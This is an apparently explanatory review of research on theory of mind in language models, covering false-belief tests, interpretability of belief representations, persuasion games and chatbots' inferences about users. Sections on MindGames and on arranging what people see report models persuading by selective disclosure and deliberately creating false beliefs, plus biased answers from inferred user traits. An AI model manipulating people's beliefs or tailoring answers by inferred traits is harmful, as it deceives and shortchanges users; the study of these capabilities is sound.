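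To answer a false-belief question properly, a reader needs to know where the object was, where it is now and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested whether the 13B model learned to track these facts first. They used the same passages but ended them with sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the…" or "The person who moved the shovel to the van was…". The model generally learned to complete these sentences earlier and more accurately than the false-belief ones. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking the scene.

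The one exception was that the model could not reliably say who had put the object in its original place. It tended to name the character who moved it later, even after the researchers rewrote the questions to differ only in the location. The same model did best on false-belief questions about the character it failed to name.

Another test used questions about the character who moves the object. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta always knows where the wine is, so "Marta thinks the wine is in the…" should end with "fridge". The 13B model was more likely to complete the sentence with "garage", including when David had been away, as if his false belief applied to Marta too. Ullman had found the same kind of error in davinci-003 when he asked about the person who had moved the cat.

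These errors are hard to explain if the model keeps a separate record of what each character knows. Rivière and colleagues suggest that it may instead respond to overlapping cues, such as what happened in the scene, whether anyone missed it, and the word "thinks". Together these cues often produce the right answer about David, but the model's answers about Marta show that it doesn't tie them to the right person.

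### What post-training adds

Some of the largest gains come after pretraining. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 on three standard tests. Base models mostly failed, even with specially designed prompts. Most of the models did worse than the children, but the largest and most heavily instruction-trained ones did better, with GPT-4 well ahead.

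Van Duijn and colleagues explain this by comparing post-training with the evolution of human communication. People communicate better when they consider what a listener knows, and others reward them for doing so and may exclude people who don't cooperate. Instruction training may work similarly by favouring replies that fit the user and the context. On this view, a model gets better at stories about Sean because its developers trained it to tailor its replies to the user.

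A simpler explanation is that a base model may have the skill but not answer questions in a form that is scored as correct. Scoring the next word mostly avoids this problem, since a base model only has to finish a sentence. With this method, the benefit of post-training is smaller and less even. Rivière and colleagues found that post-training improved the 13B OLMo 2 most on false-belief stories ending with "goes to get", which lack the cue word "thinks". Its scores on stories ending with "thinks" hardly changed, so post-training did not fix its errors on true beliefs.

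Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar pattern across model sizes. Smaller OLMo 2 models improved somewhat on false beliefs, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. On true beliefs, post-training had little effect or lowered scores, markedly so for the 32B model. If cooperative training taught models to take other people's perspectives, they would probably improve on both kinds of story. Gains on false beliefs and declines on true ones could also mean that post-training strengthens a tendency to treat characters in such stories as wrong.

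The cooperation hypothesis is also difficult to test because it can explain opposite results. Shapira and colleagues suggested that training for cooperativeness may make models worse on altered stories. Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate example answers, so gains at that stage aren't a direct response to reward. So far, the evidence doesn't favour the comparison with human evolution over simpler accounts.

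In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' sample, models with reasoning training scored higher overall than base models, but the training worsened performance on false-belief questions that used "goes to get" and lowered true-belief scores. The researchers conclude that it specialises models for false-belief questions that mention thinking. However, they measured the probability of the next word straight after the story, so the models could not write out their reasoning, as they had been trained to do. When de Haan and colleagues let Claude reason in writing, it became more reliable on altered stories. Reasoning training may therefore improve the answer a user sees even when it fails to improve the immediate answer or makes it worse.

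### What "emergence" can mean here

Kosinski called the ability spontaneous because nobody had designed it or trained models for it. OLMo 2 is better evidence for this than GPT-4, because outsiders can check its training. Its larger base models, which had not yet gone through post-training, beat chance on stories that were not in the published data. But they got many individual passages wrong, whereas ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, each of which required sixteen right answers. The OLMo 2 models had also been trained on thousands of times more language than a ten-year-old has heard.

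In the OLMo 2 results, sensitivity to what a character knows increases with each step up in model size, and even the 32B model is much less sensitive than people. This doesn't look like "emergence" in the other sense researchers use, where an ability is absent in small models and appears abruptly in larger ones.

Some individual scores do jump. Late in the 13B model's pretraining, Rivière and colleagues saw a sudden rise in the score on false-belief stories ending with "goes to get" and a simultaneous drop on true-belief stories ending with "thinks". A greater tendency to name the original location would by itself produce both changes. A researcher who tested only false beliefs could easily have mistaken the rise for the moment the model acquired theory of mind.

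## How models represent other people's beliefs internally

OLMo 2 tends to attribute David's false belief to Marta, which suggests that it keeps no separate record of what each character knows. But answers are only indirect evidence, because a model could have such a record and fail to use it, or answer correctly without one. Researchers have therefore looked for the record in models' internal activity and altered that activity to see whether the answers change.

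As a model processes a story, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model's activity at the last token of "Maxi will look in the…" must contain whatever determines the next word.

### Two points of view on a pitcher of milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using stories from BigToM, a benchmark that pairs each false-belief story with a true-belief version. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but misses it in the false-belief one. They added a statement about the pitcher and recorded the activity of every attention head at the last token. They then trained probes on this activity to tell whether the statement was true from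 Noor's point of view and whether it was true for an all-knowing observer.

| Story | Statement: the pitcher contains… | True for the observer | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor misses the swap | oat milk | no | yes |

The two right-hand columns agree in half of the rows, so a probe that detects only what is really in the pitcher would do no better than chance on Noor's column. The same is true of a probe that detects only whether she saw the swap. A probe can succeed only if it reads activity that reflects both facts together.

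Probes could read the observer's view from many attention heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaVA-Next-Video, which also takes in video.

### Reading a belief and using it

Decoding establishes only an association, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, so these probes don't show that Mistral uses the information. Mistral answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly, although probes on some of its heads decoded the characters' beliefs correctly far more often.

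Zhu and colleagues then steered the model while it answered questions about what characters believe. They pushed the activity of the heads with the most accurate probes in various directions. They repeated this with a second small model, DeepSeek-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and "both" means the model got the true-belief and false-belief versions of the same scenario right.

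| Direction of the push | Mistral: true / false / both | DeepSeek: true / false / both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Away from "true for the observer" | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| Towards "true for the character but false for the observer" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

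Steering the model along the direction a probe uses to read the character's belief had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the observer's view overpowers the character's, and weakening the observer's view did help Mistral. Like a child, Mistral therefore seems to have to set aside what it has read about the real situation, although Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model may have no perspective of its own to set aside.

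Pushing along the combined direction doubled Mistral's false-belief score, and pushing in random directions had no such effect, so activity along the combined direction does influence the answers. DeepSeek's false-belief score rose by 27 points, but the share of scenarios it got right in both versions barely changed. Much of its gain may therefore be a bias toward treating characters as mistaken, like the one the "think" vector produced in OLMo 2.

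Directions found with belief questions also carried over to other tasks. They raised Mistral's false-belief score from 30% to 40% when it had to predict a character's action, and from 22% to 38% when it had to infer a belief from an action, though its true-belief score on the second task fell from 91% to 73%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and instruction training, but irrelevant changes to the prompt affect them more than they affect representations of the observer's view.

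### How Llama 3 answers a question about Carla

Zhu and colleagues showed that some belief information affects answers, but not how a model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is ten times the size of Mistral. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When someone asks what Carla believes each container holds, the answer is coffee for the cup but "unknown" for the bottle, because she didn't see Bob fill it.

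The model finds the answer in roughly the way a cloakroom attendant finds a coat. The attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to the coat, gives the guest the other half, and later matches the two. For the question about Carla and the cup, the steps are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each item by its order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object, and coffee is the second drink.
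2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of the marks for Carla and the cup sit at the word "coffee", next to the mark for "second drink". This ties the three together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their marks also reach the last token. They match the copies at "coffee", and the last token picks up the mark "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that mark to look back at "coffee" and copies the word itself to the last token.

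Prakash and colleagues tested this by transplanting activity from a second story into the original. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer to the same question is tea. When they transplanted the last token's activity from after layer 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, because the activity already contained that word. When they transplanted it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to *beer*, which is wrong in both stories. Their account predicts this, because at that stage the activity contains only the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Memorised answers or confusion caused by the transplant would not explain why the model answered beer so consistently.

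The model uses a further step to handle what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know that the cup contains coffee. The model marks this relation at the sentence that states it, then uses the mark at the question's tokens to retrieve information about Carla. Copying the model's internal activity from a story in which one character can see the other changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what the model retrieves.

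On this account, Llama 3 stores markers that let it retrieve the answer when someone asks what Carla believes, rather than storing a complete statement such as "Carla believes the cup contains coffee". Prakash and colleagues point out that this suits a system that processes the story before the question.

The main experiments are a limited test of theory of mind. Each container holds one drink throughout, so a character may not know what it contains but never has a false belief about it. The prompt also tells the model that characters have beliefs only about what they did themselves or could observe, which is much of what a false-belief task is supposed to test. The researchers analysed only stories for which the model answered correctly. However, they report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, where characters sometimes have false beliefs, and they also analysed Qwen2.5-14B and the 405-billion-parameter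 Llama 3.1.

Qwen2.5-14B's scores also add to the evidence on post-training. In stories where no character could see another, the base version was right 87% of the time and the instruction-trained version 96%. When the story said who could observe whom, the base version fell to 43% and the instruction-trained version to 91%. The base model could mostly match characters to their own drinks, but it did much worse when it had to account for what they saw.

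### One place for beliefs and facts

If models retrieve beliefs when they need them, they may have no special place to store them, as Steele, Wen and Han (2026) argue in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and found a small part of the models' activity that holds the colour. When they replaced it with the same part from a story about another colour, the answer about Anna's belief changed to that colour. The replacement had 89% to 95% as strong an effect on answers about the cup's real colour. So this part, which they call a slot, does not indicate whether its contents are a belief or a fact.

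The distinction between Anna's belief and the real colour appears in a different part of the model's activity, when it processes the question. Steele and colleagues call this part a router. Altering it makes the model answer a question about Anna's belief with the real colour, or a question about the real colour with the one Anna believes, without bringing in a colour from another story. They found the same arrangement in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2. It also applied when the text didn't state Anna's belief and the model had to infer it from what she saw. Prakash and colleagues' mechanism explains that inference.

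A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports that the router isn't specific to beliefs. In three models with about 3 billion parameters, the part that controls answers about beliefs also largely controls answers about fiction, the past and what would be true if things were different. A model seems to treat "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as it treats "In the painting, the cup is blue". People appear to work differently, since older autistic children can say what an outdated photograph shows but still fail the Sally-Anne test.

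These experiments use a few sentence patterns and mostly colours, and the researchers say they don't test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs. In the first paper, models with 3 billion parameters couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character saw, so the companion paper's results may apply only to beliefs the text states outright. The finding still changes how to interpret a probe result, because a probe can read Noor's belief from a model that has no separate store of beliefs, provided that the model has already combined what happened with what she saw.

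*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on nested beliefs, and its results also fit the retrieval account. When the models wrongly answered a question about what one character thinks another believes, they usually gave what the second character believes. In the story where Maxi secretly watches his mother move the chocolate, a model making this error would say where Maxi will go instead of where his mother expects him to go. With four levels of belief, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question.

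To see which part of the story the models relied on, the researchers hid one paragraph at a time. When a model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the relevant event made that answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When a model mistakenly answered a shorter question, the paragraph relevant to the shorter question usually mattered most. The models were therefore using evidence from the story, but for the wrong perspective. Accuracy on the hardest questions rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen3 when a separate program worked through the levels one by one.

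### Damaging a few parameters

Researchers can also look for a record of beliefs inside a model by damaging the model and seeing what it can no longer do. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parameters that matter most for false-belief tasks. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study under a new title in August 2025, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work.

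Researchers estimated how much a model's error on Kosinski's theory-of-mind tasks would grow if each parameter changed slightly. Their estimate was the average of g² over the examples, where g is the rate at which the error changes with the parameter. They made the same estimate for ordinary web text. They then took the parameters that mattered most for the tasks, excluded those that mattered most for web text, and set the rest to the average value of the other parameters in the same part of the model. Changing as few as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to lower scores on the tasks, while random changes were not.

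Average scores fell by between 6 and 23 percentage points in 13 of the 15 models. However, the researchers tried many sizes for the set of parameters and reported the one that did the most damage to each model, which exaggerates the effect. The damage also wasn't specific to false beliefs. In the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B, the score on stories in which a character has a false belief about a container's contents rose from 87.5% to 96%, while the score on the control stories in which the character looks inside fell from 41% to 17%.

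The same changes also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage of text and at MMLU, a general exam that covers 57 subjects. The base Llama 3 8B became about 21% worse at predicting ordinary text, by the usual measure. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models encode the position of each word. Disturbing this encoding made attention heads draw information from the wrong places. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this method of encoding positions, scored slightly higher after the changes.

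The parameters are therefore not a theory-of-mind module. A model that loses track of where things are in a text will do badly on Sally-Anne for the same reason it does badly at copying a paragraph. This may be related to the order marks that Prakash and colleagues found, but Wu and colleagues didn't test for a connection. We should expect some overlap between social reasoning and language in any case. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, report evidence that theory of mind in language models works together with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

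### Matching answers or matching the computation

Whether these studies show theory of mind in language models depends on how the term is defined. Hu and colleagues describe two main standards. Under the first, a model's answer must match the mental state that people would infer from the same action. Under the second, the procedure that produces the answer must match the one people use. They think much of the dispute comes from researchers using different standards. Most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most claims that they lack it rest on tests with altered stories, which are meant to show that the procedure differs.

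Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard, and they illustrate the problem with the first using the mirror test. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching its own forehead counts as recognising itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test could still be a good one for children.

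If models are judged only by their answers, Mistral does badly on false beliefs, regardless of what a probe can read from its activity. By that standard, Llama 3 passes, answering over 90% of questions about Prakash and colleagues' stories correctly, and its method matters only for predicting when it might fail. Wu and colleagues' experiment then shows only that damaged models give worse answers.

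If the procedure matters, Prakash and colleagues provide the most useful evidence. The switch to "beer" is hard to explain if the model was recalling stored answers, so it rules out the crudest kind of pattern matching for these stories. It doesn't show that Llama 3 reasons as people do, because the prompt supplied the link between seeing and believing, and matching marks would also help a model remember who ordered which drink. Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral's activity distinguishes two points of view, which a human-like procedure would presumably require, but the model often failed to act on the difference. Wu and colleagues' result is weak evidence about the procedure, because people also need to follow a story before they can reason about its characters.

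The stricter standard is hard to apply in practice because psychologists don't agree on what f is. Hu and colleagues list several possibilities. People may reason backwards from an action using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they themselves would do, or respond more directly to visible cues. None of the three studies compared a model's internal steps with a person's.

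Comparing models' mistakes with people's is one way to make progress without settling that question. *Mechanist* (2026), a study by an automated research system, reports that models have two separable sets of attention heads for handling beliefs. It also reports that failures to coordinate them resemble two human errors, in which people let their own knowledge distort their judgement about someone else or let someone else's view distort their own. Separate heads are compatible with a shared slot, since Steele and colleagues also found different routers for beliefs and facts. The resemblance suggests that models and people may use similar procedures, but different procedures can produce the same mistakes as well as the same correct answers.

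## Whether models use what they infer when they act

A model can represent a belief without using it, as Zhu and colleagues found with Mistral. A model can also correctly report what someone believes but fail to use that belief when deciding what to do. This second failure matters more for influence. A chatbot may recognise that Nadia feels guilty about missing Tom's birthday dinner, but this affects her only if it changes the reply. Most theory-of-mind tests can't detect this failure because they only include questions about a character's mind.

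### Three questions about a can of crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured this gap with two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model then answers three questions, each with two possible answers:

1. Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
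3. She pays. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators judged valid. They tested 21 models, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
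| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o's 15.3% on the last question reflects a consistent error. Its answers fault Mary for buying crisps that only the reader knows are mouldy, much as 3-year-olds expect Maxi to look where the chocolate really is. Telling models to think step by step helped only a little. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, though the neighbour doesn't know about the snake.

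The test exaggerates the gap because the main character is ignorant in every story, which makes "she doesn't know" and "it was reasonable" always the right answers. A model that leans towards negative answers would score very well on the first question and very badly on the last. Meta's tiny Llama 3.2 1B got 91.8% on the first question but 22.1% and 49.3% on the other two, so its first score probably reflects this bias.

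A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that models can infer something without using it. When the researchers included the model's own answer to the first question in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what Mary would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether her action was reasonable. Claude could use the inference but often didn't unless reminded of it. With the same reminder, GPT-4o scored only 42.2% on whether the action was reasonable.

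### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Even in these stories, the model is only an observer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they don't test how a model adapts to a new partner. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond rationally to what others do. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock every round, predicting rock takes literal theory of mind, and playing paper in response takes functional theory of mind.

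Riemer and colleagues found that many open models were good at predicting a partner's behavior but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partner's strategy was very simple. They criticize benchmark designers for borrowing tests made for people and assuming that models resemble people. It's reasonable to expect a person who predicts that an opponent will play rock to play paper, but a model may make the same prediction and not act on it.

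"Broken" is too strong, since these tests can still measure how well a model predicts. But the distinction is useful, and it fits the result of Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, in which DeepSeek's model failed to adapt to the employer.

### Finding out what someone wants

Persuasion is a harder test because the persuader has to change what someone else believes. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, making nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five and prefers C, but would choose B if it knew all nine. To win, the persuader has to disclose two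 particular facts and withhold two others.

Suppose the target wants slower development and more public trust. If the persuader says that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader adds that B slows development and raises trust, the target switches to B and the persuader loses.

The target is a simple program that believes what it is told, answers questions honestly and volunteers nothing. The persuader can't lie. It can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition.

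Disclosing facts at random rarely works. If a persuader makes n random disclosures, possibly with repeats, the chance of disclosing neither harmful fact is (7/9)ⁿ. If it discloses neither, the chance that it discloses both needed facts is 1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ. The chance of success is the product of these two probabilities, which is highest when n is 6, at 7.5%.

The researchers tested 124 people and several models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 with the same people.

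| Persuader | Revealed: games won | Hidden: games won |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | about 18% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

In the revealed condition, the persuader only has to work out which facts will sway the choice, and reasoning models are good at this. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't reason at length before answering, won no more than 20% of these games.

In the hidden condition, the models mostly failed because they didn't ask enough. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. A persuader can't withdraw a fact after disclosing it, so a model that discloses facts this early may lose before it has learned anything about the target. People won more often as the conversation went on, but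 models did about equally well whether they sent one message or eight.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds (they understand how beliefs and desires produce actions) and that the language models lack one. A less sweeping possible explanation is that post-training taught the models to give complete answers straight away, which works against them in this game. In the follow-up, Moore and colleagues accept that trouble with planning over several steps could also explain the results, as could the target's unnatural refusal to volunteer anything.

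Changes to the instructions support these narrower explanations. When each turn required an explicit choice between asking and disclosing, o1-preview won 80% of hidden games, about as many as when it could see everything. Showing it an example of a successful game raised its win rate to 60%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but they suggest that o1-preview has at least some ability to plan around someone else's mind. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences led it to ask more but not to win more. Models without reasoning training also asked more under the new instructions, in some cases in every game, but won no more often, apparently because they couldn't use the answers.

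Seeing the target's beliefs and preferences didn't help human persuaders, so they were better at asking questions than at working out what to disclose. Despite failing in the hidden condition, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders when the targets were people, so it isn't a poor persuader in general.

### Creating a belief by arranging what someone sees

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can produce beliefs in others without talking to them. The model moves people and objects around a simulated building to achieve a set of goals. One goal, for example, is for Olivia to end up in the conference room, believing that the laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The model has to put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, send her to the conference room, and then move the laptop to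 the cabinet while she is away, just as Anne moves Sally's marble in the Sally-Anne story.

Some tasks combined up to three goals of this kind, and some involved beliefs about beliefs. Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. The models also answered questions about ready-made stories that ended with the same beliefs, and passed a story only if they got every question about it right. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and variances that Slater and colleagues publish.

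| Player | False beliefs: answering questions | False beliefs: acting | True beliefs: acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| People | not tested | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 86% |

Sonnet, Opus and Gemini show a clear gap between answering questions about beliefs and producing those beliefs. Gemini answered the questions correctly but failed to produce the beliefs in 238 of the 440 false-belief tasks. GPT-5 shows no gap. It succeeded at 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had got wrong, so its answers are weak evidence of what it can do. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format. GPT-5 could also choose its own route to each goal,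 which may have been easier to follow than the story it was given.

The two Haiku models could operate the simulation well enough to produce true beliefs, which mostly requires letting people see what happens. They almost never managed to produce a false belief, which requires controlling what people miss.

Models find true beliefs easier to produce than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign because it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than deceptive ones, but it isn't very reassuring. People show a gap of 34 percentage points, presumably because false beliefs are harder to arrange, while the gap for GPT-5, the most capable model tested, is only 8. The study also doesn't measure whether models would choose to create a false belief, only whether they can when told to.

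The simulated world is much simpler than a real office. Characters go where the player sends them, notice everything in the room and never guess. The player doesn't have to find out what anyone wants, which was the part of MindGames that o3 failed. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human players used a drag-and-drop display after people did unexpectedly badly with a text version in a pilot. The models' results varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception. The setting shouldn't affect the logic of the task, so this suggests that the models' skill is less general.

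### Choosing the same word as someone else

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can coordinate without communicating. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word. The best choice is a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and the best choice depends on what each player knows.

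| Who knows the other's profession | Best word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't allow for a tailor, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

Each player also knows how much the other knows. A model that always picks the word closest to its own profession fails in all three conditions, and one that always looks for common ground succeeds only in the first.

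Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found the best word almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models found it in only 20% to 30% of games in which one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's profession, they almost always failed unless prompted to think about what the other player knew, and even then most succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games. Gemini also struggled without that prompt.

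The models' written reasoning suggests two kinds of failure. When one player knew more, models often misjudged or ignored what the other player knew. When neither player knew, they tended to choose the word that suited their own profession. In many other games, they described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to coordinate, another case of models not acting on what they infer.

The results are preliminary. With only ten scenarios, each model's score for a given condition and prompt is based on ten games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which may have given it an advantage. Nobody has tested people on the game, and some of the "best" words are debatable. For example, a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might reasonably guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches".

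### Prompts, written reasoning and newer models

Prompts help most when they supply the step that the model leaves out. Gu and colleagues' reminder restated what Mary knew, and the explicit choice in MindGames presented asking a question as an option on every turn. General advice to think step by step helped much less, as GPT-4o's reasoning about the snake shows. The testers could write these targeted prompts because they already knew which step was missing, which an ordinary user is unlikely to know.

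Written reasoning doesn't reliably fix this either. It probably helped o1-preview in the revealed version of MindGames, but it didn't lead o3 to ask enough questions in the hidden version. In Rocca and colleagues' game, prompting models to reason reduced accidental matches but reliably improved coordination only in the most capable models.

Training can also raise scores without producing good reasoning. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, taught models with 7 billion parameters to write useful accounts of who believed what. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, but their reasoning shrank to short, less meaningful text. Supervised fine-tuning, which didn't explicitly train models to reason step by step, often did as well or better. A higher score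 on a question-and-answer benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a procedure it could use elsewhere.

The gap has narrowed in the best recent models, but only for some tasks. GPT-5 can arrange what characters see about as well as it can answer questions about them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adapts to what a partner knows when the prompt states it. But GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview at predicting what Mary would do. These studies show no progress yet on tasks where a model first has to find out what someone thinks. On hidden games, o3 won fewer than o1-preview, and no study tested a newer model. None of the studies included the newest flagship models on any task.

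This last weakness matters less when chatbot users volunteer what a persuader would otherwise have to ask, as they often do. Nadia tells her chatbot that she feels terrible and that Tom makes everything about himself. This puts the chatbot closer to the revealed condition, where reasoning models did best.

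## What chatbots infer about the person they are talking to

Researchers studying what chatbots infer about people like Nadia began with traits such as age and gender, which they can check against the facts. More recently they have studied what users want from a conversation, which is harder to check but more relevant to flattery.

### Age, gender, education and social status

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They found no suitable collection of real conversations that recorded users' traits, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait. To read a trait, they ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained probes on the chatbot's activity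 at the end of that sentence. They trained a second set of probes, for steering, on the activity at the end of the user's last message.

The researchers then wrote 30 questions for each trait whose answers might depend on that trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with its activity pushed towards a different version of the trait each time, such as male and then female. GPT-4 had to match the two answers to the two users, and guessing would be right half the time.

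| Trait | Accuracy of the reading probes | GPT-4 right after steering with the reading probes | GPT-4 right after steering with the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

Some of the changes affected the content of the answers as well as their style. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its internal activity towards representing a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A chatbot's model of the user can therefore make its answers worse even when it isn't flattering them.

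Chen and colleagues built these probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner, which displays the inferred traits beside the chat and lets users change them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, 78% of the inferences about age, gender and education were correct. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have done better, at about 86%, because all the participants had degrees, 11 were women and probably none was over 64. Averaged over whole conversations, the inferences were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

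Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the chatbot's behavior matched a wrong inference about the user. In one, a man had said nothing about his gender, but the dashboard listed him as female and the chatbot suggested dresses. For questions about influence, what the chatbot infers about a user matters more than whether the inference is correct.

Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the traits the chatbot attributed to them. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his Maldives itinerary from ten days to eight. Three noticed that they got more detailed answers when their gender was set to male.

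### Reading the user or reading the words

Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in a talk whether probe results show "a world model or a word model". If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it may only be detecting words that tend to go with wealth rather than anything about the user.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, show that probes trained on artificial text can do much worse on natural conversations. They trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit cue to a trait, then applied them to natural conversations and compared the readings with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.99 on messages with cues and 0.43 on natural conversations, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on natural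 conversations scored 0.70. TalkTuner's role-played conversations are subtler than a one-line cue, but its near-perfect accuracy on them is still a poor guide to how well it infers the traits of real users.

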